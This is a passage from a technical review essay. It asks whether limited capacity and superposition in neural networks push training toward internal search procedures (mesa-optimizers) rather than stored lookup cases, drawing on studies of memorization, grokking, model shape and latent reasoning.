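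A layer with thousands of neurons has ample room for 128 perpendicular keys, so lack of dimensions cannot be the only reason these particular keys overlap. But a sample of 128 does not show how many other facts the layer holds, so these results do not give a count of features.

The trend also does not hold across model families. The Llama-2 models had lower kurtosis than smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, which would mean stronger superposition in larger models. Hu and colleagues suggest that the architecture is responsible. Llama-2 was also trained on much more text, so its layers may have had more to store.

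### Larger models and larger dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders can help investigate whether larger models have more to represent. Gao and colleagues trained them on language models of different sizes while keeping the number of active latents the same. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly than in smaller models.

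The larger models' activations needed bigger dictionaries, which suggests that demand for representational capacity grows with model size. Spreading the same features over more dimensions should not have had this effect. The larger models may represent more features in total. They may also activate more features at once, in which case the same number of active latents would account for less of each activation vector. Either change would use some of the added capacity. But the larger models are also wider, so the result does not show whether the number of features per dimension rose or fell. Dictionary size is also a poor measure of how many features a model has.

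A smaller comparison suggests the opposite. In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B to examine a handful of concepts, such as months and chemical elements. The representations were more dispersed in the larger models and changed proportionally less when the researchers added noise. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the three models come from different families and each had its own autoencoder.

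### How fast width and demand grow

Width grows slowly with model size, because developers also add layers. Liu, Liu and Gore found that the number of parameters in the Chinchilla models grew as about $m^{2.52}$, where $m$ is the width. A model with a hundred times as many parameters was therefore only about six times as wide.

The best shape may favour depth even more. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models with 152 combinations of depth and width at twelve sizes, from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. The depth with the lowest loss grew as about $P^{0.46}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters, and the corresponding width grew as about $P^{0.27}$. At these rates, a model with a hundred times as many parameters would be about eight times as deep but only 3.5 times as wide. These exponents come from one training recipe,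 so they may not hold for much larger models.

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports that the best width also grew slowly with computation in a toy model of training. It increased as about the 0.27th power of the computing budget, so it slightly less than doubled each time the budget grew tenfold. Superposition sped up learning by letting the network learn rare and common features in parallel, but width still limited the network's final performance.

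A model's vocabulary need not grow with the model, so the number of tokens per dimension can fall even if width grows slowly. The number of concepts a model can learn, however, may grow with the amount of training text. If the frequencies of concepts, like those of words, are inversely proportional to their rank, and a model can learn a concept only after seeing it some minimum number of times, then ten times as much text would make nearly ten times as many concepts learnable. Developers usually train larger models on more text, as Sun and colleagues did, using between 96 and 306 bytes per parameter. The number of learnable concepts could therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of parameters, P.

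Features per dimension fall only if the number of features grows more slowly than width. Width grows with parameter count P as about $P^{0.40}$ for models shaped like Chinchilla and $P^{0.27}$ on the path that Sun and colleagues found. If features grew in proportion to P, a hundredfold increase in parameters would raise features per dimension about 16-fold in the first case and 29-fold in the second. With a fixed vocabulary, the same increase would reduce tokens per dimension by a factor of about 6 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. Superposition could therefore decrease in the head while increasing in the middle layers of the same model.

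Interference depends mainly on how many features are active at once. Above the transition, Guo and colleagues find that the summed loss grows roughly as

$$\frac{k^2}{m}\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

If the number of active features k and the width m both double, the loss per active feature stays about the same. A larger model with more features active at once could therefore have as much interference as a smaller one, despite its extra width.

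### Why the measures disagree

The next table compares the main measures.

| Source | What it measures | How it changes with size |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and Gore | Share of tokens with a nonzero row | Stays at 100% |
| Liu, Liu and Gore | Mean squared overlap of token rows | Falls roughly as 1/m |
| Guo and colleagues | Represented features per dimension in a toy model | Rises, then falls |
| Hu and colleagues | Kurtosis of overlaps between facts | Rises within families |
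| Gao and colleagues | Latents needed for a given error | Rises |
| Sun and colleagues | Sensitivity of the output to the input | Falls with loss among the best shapes |

For the last of these, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its input, and how much the responses to different changes overlap, which they call "gradient superposition". Unlike the other measures, this one covers the whole computation from input to output. Among models with the same number of parameters, shapes with lower loss also had lower sensitivity at sizes of 10 million parameters or more, with correlations of at least 0.95. The correlations were slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million parameters. The measure combines the size of the responses with their overlap, so a lower value does not mean that the model represents fewer features per dimension.

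Even a single definition can give opposite trends, depending on the permitted error. Shi and colleagues define the degree of superposition as the number of features per dimension that a decoder can recover, for a given type of decoder, distribution of features and permitted error. If the 50,000 tokens discussed earlier have random directions and ten features are active at strength 1, the same formula gives interference in a linear reading a standard deviation of about 0.11 at width 768 and 0.03 at width 12,288. With a permitted error of 0.15, both layers recover every token, so the degree of superposition falls from 65 to 4.1 as the layer widens. With a permitted error of 0.05, the narrow layer recovers none of the tokens and the wide layer recovers them all, so the degree rises from zero to 4.1.

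Comparing superposition across model sizes requires the same list of features, the same standard of accuracy and the same type of readout. A fixed list shows how much more room each listed feature gets in a larger model, but not how much of the added width goes to new features. A second test, in which the list grows with the model's knowledge, would measure that. Existing studies each cover part of this, but none runs both tests in the inner layers of language models.

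### The value of further width

For the compression argument, it matters more whether further width would still reduce the loss. If the width-dependent part of the loss is C/m, the marginal value of width is

$$\lambda=-\frac{dL}{dm}=\frac{C}{m^2}$$

Width then still limits the model at every finite size, but less and less tightly. Going from 768 to 12,288 dimensions reduces the benefit of adding one more by a factor of 256. A standard layer of width m has about 12m² weights, so widening it by one dimension adds about 24m weights, which is 16 times as many at the larger width. The gain per added weight therefore falls by a factor of about 4,000 if the number of layers stays the same. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest for a similar reason that scaling by width is reaching its limits, because wider models are possible but inefficient. They observe that models between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters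 seem to have grown mainly in depth.

The largest models could still benefit from more width. Suppose a developer divides a fixed number of parameters between width and depth to get the lowest loss. At the best division, moving a few parameters from one to the other would not lower the loss, so the last parameters added to width reduce the loss as much as the last ones added to depth. If more parameters would improve such a model, then so would more width, however many features it represents per dimension.

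## Whether pressure on stored features favours search over lookup

Even if language models are short of capacity, whichever resource is scarce, the compression argument holds only under further conditions. The shortage must be severe enough to make stored cases worth replacing, training must find a shorter policy to replace them, and that policy must be a search. Superposition weakens the pressure to replace stored cases, because it lets a network keep cases that it would otherwise have to drop.

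### How sharing cheapens stored cases

Lookup policies suit superposition because, as Anthropic notes in discussing memorized text, the stored cases are mutually exclusive and so cannot interfere with one another.

In principle, two dimensions can hold any number of such cases. Space the directions of T cases evenly around a circle of radius R. When one case is active at strength 1, its own reading is R², its neighbours' readings are R² cos(2π/T), and the rest are lower. An offset of −R² cos(2π/T), followed by a ReLU, sets every reading to zero except the correct one. That reading is exactly 1 if

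$$R^2=\frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/T)}$$

The radius is 1.2 for five cases, 22.5 for a hundred and 225 for a thousand. It grows in proportion to the number of cases, T, so finite precision or weight decay eventually limits how large T can be.

Features that can occur together do interfere, and the squaring model of Scherlis and colleagues shows how far sharing still helps. In that model, sharing can make another dimension more valuable. But the compression argument depends on how much loss the network would save if it no longer needed one of its features, since that is what a search procedure would offer. For equally important features with kurtosis κ, the saving without sharing is always κ − 1. With sharing, differentiating the total loss with respect to n at a fixed width gives

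$$(\kappa-1)\left[1-\frac{(\kappa-1)(\kappa-3)}{\left(\kappa-3+2n/m\right)^2}\right]$$

At κ = 36, which corresponds to features that are active 5 per cent of the time, the figures are as follows.

| Features per dimension (n/m) | Loss saved per feature removed, without sharing | Loss saved per feature removed, with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 35 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 35 | 20.6 |
| 20 | 35 | 27.4 |

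When features share dimensions, removing one always saves less than it would without sharing, though the reduction shrinks as the layer gets more crowded. For rare features, the reduction stays large at much higher levels of crowding. If each feature is active once in a million inputs, then even with a thousand features per dimension, removing one saves only about 0.2 per cent of what it would save without sharing. The compression argument needs pressure on long lists of special cases, but most of those cases are rare, so superposition relieves the pressure most there.

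Some pressure towards search remains, because interference still adds to the loss and a procedure that replaced many features at once would remove much of that loss. At κ = 36, going from ten features per dimension to five removes nearly three-quarters of the loss, since the remaining features also have more room. But gradient descent has to reach the procedure through small changes, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. Partial progress towards one would then do little to lower the loss, while each extra stored case can lower it immediately.

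### Training when the data outgrow the model

Superposition lets a model store features in fewer dimensions, but every stored case still takes up bits in the weights. The model runs out of bits as the training data grow, and researchers have studied what happens then in two sets of experiments.

Tom Henighan and others at Anthropic trained the toy model on limited data in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023). Their network had 10,000 features and, in the main experiments, two dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 0.001, so a typical example combined about ten of them. With few examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the activation vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon. The network represented each example as if it were a feature. With many thousands of examples, it stored five of the real features as a pentagon and largely left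 out the other 9,995. At dataset sizes between these two cases, its error on new data rose before falling again, a form of double descent.

The network had two dimensions throughout, far too few for 10,000 features, so a shortage of width alone cannot explain why it stopped storing examples. Superposition was present before and after the change. Finding it in a trained model therefore does not show whether the model has memorized examples or learned general features.

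Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the result and tested two explanations in a comment published with the study. If the network changes strategy because it has run out of room for examples, stronger weight decay should make it change sooner, because it limits the length of the vectors. Weight decay made no visible difference. The change depended instead on repetition, with networks learning general features once each feature had appeared in the data roughly ten times, which takes about 10,000 examples at a probability of 0.001. The pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions, and Jermyn thought the explanation might be incomplete. He also found that repeating a single example five times in a dataset of 30,000 was enough for the network to store it in place of one of the five general features.

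Transformers provide evidence that capacity matters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) divides what a model learns from its data into unintended memorization, which is information about the particular dataset, and generalization, which is information about the process that produced it. The paper estimates both from how much the model helps to compress the data. Random strings of tokens contain nothing general to learn, so everything the model stores about them is memorization. The amount stored levelled off at the roughly 3.6 bits per parameter mentioned earlier. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 random sequences of 64 tokens.

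On ordinary text, models memorized examples until the dataset reached their capacity. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached this size and improved rapidly beyond it, while memorization declined. Morris and colleagues propose, as "one theory", that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalization.

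This supports the compression argument better than superposition does, because it concerns the number of parameters. It also applies to large models. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 29 billion bits, and the text would hold about 500 times as much even if each token contained only one bit worth memorizing. Repetition could account for part of the effect, since larger datasets repeat more patterns. But larger models also needed more data before they began to generalize, which repetition alone does not predict.

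A model can generalize even when it has enough capacity to memorize its training data, however. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime p, using half of all possible questions for training and the rest for testing. Networks on such tasks often show grokking, in which they fit the training data long before they can answer new questions. For p = 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, which a model of this type can hold in roughly 55,000 parameters. Models with more than enough capacity to memorize these answers still generalized without the delay seen in grokking.

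Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how many epochs, or passes through the data, a model took to memorize random answers of the same total size, and how many it took to generalize on the real task. Memorization time depended on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill, and was about

$$12.1\,e^{11.1f}$$

epochs for f between about 0.02 and 0.5. Filling half the capacity would take around 3,100 epochs, and filling a tenth only 37. In smaller models the general solution therefore arrived first. In larger ones memorization was faster, and generalization followed later. The model size at which the two times crossed correlated with the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset. The fitted formulas also predicted that no model size would show grokking consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes tested showed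 a delay in all ten runs.

Limited capacity relative to the data thus slows memorization, which favours general solutions well before the model is full. But the larger models also found general solutions, despite having plenty of room to store the answers, so the shortage affected when models generalized more than whether they did.

### General solutions that do not search

None of these results shows a network learning to search. The five features in the toy network are only a better choice of what to store. The general patterns in text might include grammar, spelling and common facts, and a network can use all of these without comparing options.

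Modular division shows the difference, because search is only one of the short ways to do it. To divide 3 by 5 modulo 7, a search tries each number from 0 to 6 until one, multiplied by 5, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The answer is 2, since 5 × 2 = 10. A direct method multiplies 3 by 3, the inverse of 5, and gets 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. For a large prime, both methods are far shorter than a table of answers. Song and Ye cite work by Nanda and colleagues, which found that the general solution in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic uses Fourier circuits. These circuits represent numbers as points on circles and combine them by trigonometry, so they resemble the direct method more than trial and error.

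A shortage of parameters could therefore favour formulas, reusable features or better heuristics as easily as search.

### The cost of running a search

Even where search is the shortest policy, a network may lack the computation or memory to run it. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that description length does not measure the resources needed to run a program. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. The code is very short, but the running time is impractically long. A neural network has fixed limits, which Vendrov imagines as at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. A search would use resources that could otherwise go to a better set of heuristics.

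Hubinger and colleagues had similarly expected penalties on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and penalties on running time to disfavour them, since a time penalty rewards working out heuristics in advance. They conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem could never be a mesa-optimizer.

The design of transformers increases the number of weights that search needs. As *Searching for Search* (2022), from the AI company Conjecture, points out, each layer has its own weights, so a subroutine that runs several times in one pass must be learned separately in several layers. A search whose basic step takes 10,000 weights and has to run 20 times would need 200,000. At 2 bits per weight, those 200,000 weights could instead store the turns of 80 mazes with 5,000 two-way junctions each. A network that could reuse the step would need only 10,000 weights for it, enough to store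 four such mazes. An instruction to "repeat 20 times" would make the written program equally short for both networks, but a shortage of parameters limits the number of weights, not the length of the program.

Replies to Vendrov mostly questioned his picture of search as a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. One commenter expected networks to combine search with a large store of heuristics, so that they needed to consider few options. Vendrov agreed that there is a continuum, but said he would not call an algorithm "search-like" if it relied almost entirely on heuristics. Another commenter argued that humans could not have built steam engines with heuristics alone, except through long evolutionary trial and error. Vendrov attributed more of human success to accumulated culture. He also pointed to AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft very well,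 probably without comparing many possible moves.

The fullest reply is the forum post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). It defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in any goal from a broad class and returns a plan for it. Such a process can save computation by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the straight line to the exit the best route, and the length of that line indicates which branches to try first. The same method produces heuristics for many other problems. Search can also break a problem into smaller ones of the same kind. For example, the procedure that plans a route from Los Angeles to Seattle through Sacramento can also plan each leg. One compact procedure would therefore serve many goals.

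Vendrov said these arguments made him substantially more inclined to expect networks to learn something like A*, an algorithm that explores the most promising partial routes first. He accepted the argument from smaller problems only for recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly, and still rejected the compression argument. His original post had also made an exception for tasks such as random mazes, where heuristics have no shortcuts to exploit and search needs few extra resources.

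Language models can get around part of the limit on steps by writing out their reasoning. Each token they write triggers another pass through the same weights, so a single copy of a subroutine can run hundreds of times. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) describes training on written reasoning as a crucial part of how developers now build large language models. The extra computation makes search more feasible than it looked in 2022, but a model would gain it whether or not its weights were full.

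### Compactness without a shortage

A rival argument for expecting compact policies doesn't depend on a shortage of capacity. According to johnswentworth, a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network produce it and training is more likely to find it.

A simple count shows why the size of the network drops out. Suppose that a network has P parameters with b bits each, and that a policy fixes c of those bits and leaves the others free. The policy then corresponds to $2^{bP-c}$ settings of the weights. If a search procedure fixes $c_s$ bits and a lookup policy fixes $c_l$, the ratio between them is

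$$\frac{2^{bP-c_s}}{2^{bP-c_l}}=2^{\,c_l-c_s}$$

A procedure that is 100 bits shorter can be implemented by about 10³⁰ times as many settings, however large P is. If training picked settings at random from those that fit the data, a network with ample room for the lookup policy would still be far more likely to contain the search procedure.

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) studied networks with random weights, keeping only those that classify all the training data correctly. They proved that such a network typically generalizes well if a narrower "teacher" network could have produced the labels. The number of training examples needed is roughly proportional to the teacher's complexity, not to the size of the selected network. They also cite experiments in which random networks selected this way usually generalized as well as trained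 ones.

The theorem favours policies that a small network can carry out, which need not be short programs. A search that has to repeat a subroutine in 20 layers would need a teacher network with all 20 copies. The free-parameter argument therefore doesn't depend on a shortage of capacity, but it still disfavours search that needs such repetition.

Vendrov doubted that the argument describes real training. He thought that gradient descent with weight decay favours weights with a small sum of squares, which need not have a short description. As a counterexample to the general claim, he considered a network consisting of a single square matrix. A random matrix almost always has an inverse and has no description shorter than a list of its entries, so choosing one at random does not favour simplicity. He also argued that if most parameters were free, developers should be able to compress GPT-3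 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In his experience at the time, performance dropped sharply after roughly a twofold reduction.

Lucius Bushnaq, replying under the post by johnswentworth, saw no reason to expect a tenfold reduction. If half of the directions in which the weights can move leave the loss unchanged, the set of solutions is already very large. Each of these directions may also combine many weights, in which case they can't be exploited by deleting individual weights. Bushnaq had calculations suggesting that solutions occupy more room when the network has fewer and weaker independent features. If so, training would favour fewer features even in a layer with spare dimensions. He was not sure that this is the same as favouring short descriptions, and a network with fewer features might still use them for heuristics.

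### Holding several options at once

Interference from superposition may also affect search more than lookup. A lookup policy has to recognise one case at a time, while a search that compares options in parallel has to keep the features for all of them active at once. Interference depends far more on the number of active features than on the total number, so switching to search could increase interference even if it removed most of the stored features.

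Li and colleagues' formula for a threshold readout gives a sense of scale. Suppose the context keeps 41 features active and each option adds five more.

| Policy | Active features (k) | Total features (n) | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, one case active | 46 | 1 million | 3,000 |
| Lookup with ten times as many features | 46 | 10 million | 3,300 |
| Search over ten options in parallel | 91 | 1 million | 6,200 |
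| The same search with a tenth of the features | 91 | 100,000 | 5,500 |

A layer of width 4,096 could support either lookup policy but neither search. These figures are theoretical and assume random directions. A network could avoid the problem by considering options one at a time, which takes more steps, or by keeping them at different token positions, each of which has its own activation vector.

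Research on latent reasoning comes closest to testing this. In Coconut, one such method, a model feeds its last activation vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. In this literature, "superposition" means that a vector holds several candidate next steps at once, whether or not their directions overlap. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can use such vectors to find which of two nodes in a network of one-way links is reachable from a starting point. Each vector holds many search frontiers, so the model explores all the routes in parallel. It needs at most as many steps as the network's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between nodes.

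Their proof avoids interference by assuming that all tokens have perpendicular directions. It also sets aside three blocks of dimensions, each with room for the whole vocabulary, so a model with 50,000 tokens would have to be more than 150,000 dimensions wide. The proof therefore shows that parallel search is possible when width is abundant, whereas the compression argument assumes that width is scarce.

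Trained models sometimes hold several candidates at once. Zhu and colleagues found that this emerged in a small transformer even though its training examples showed only the best path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) attributes this, in a simplified two-layer model, to a bound on how strongly the model favours particular next steps during training, which keeps it from committing fully to one route. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025), models trained for latent reasoning on school mathematics problems spread their evidence over three or four lines of reasoning on average.

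Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found much less of this in models that had first learned to predict ordinary text. When they gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, weighted mixtures of tokens as input, it processed them almost exactly like single tokens. But the mixtures were already close to single tokens, with an average entropy equivalent to about 1.2 equally weighted tokens, so there was little to preserve. The results for fine-tuned models are stronger evidence. GPT-2, trained with Coconut on a task designed to require parallel exploration, scored 99 per cent both with and without its latent steps, because it had learned to get the answer in a single pass. In three other models, removing the latent steps lowered the score by at most one percentage point.

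Small models trained from scratch did depend on latent steps. A model with two layers and 768 dimensions reached 94.5 per cent accuracy with them and 13.8 per cent without. Increasing the depth to twelve layers did not help, as accuracy with latent steps was 91.2 per cent. Width had a much larger effect than depth, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call width a bottleneck for parallel exploration.

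This would be expected if holding several options strains the activation vector, but the experiment does not isolate interference. The task had only 40 tokens, so 40 dimensions would have been enough to give each token its own direction. The construction by Zhu and colleagues would need over 120 because it keeps three copies of that space. A wider model also has more weights. If interference does cause the bottleneck, too little width would hold back parallel search even while too few parameters favoured a shorter policy.
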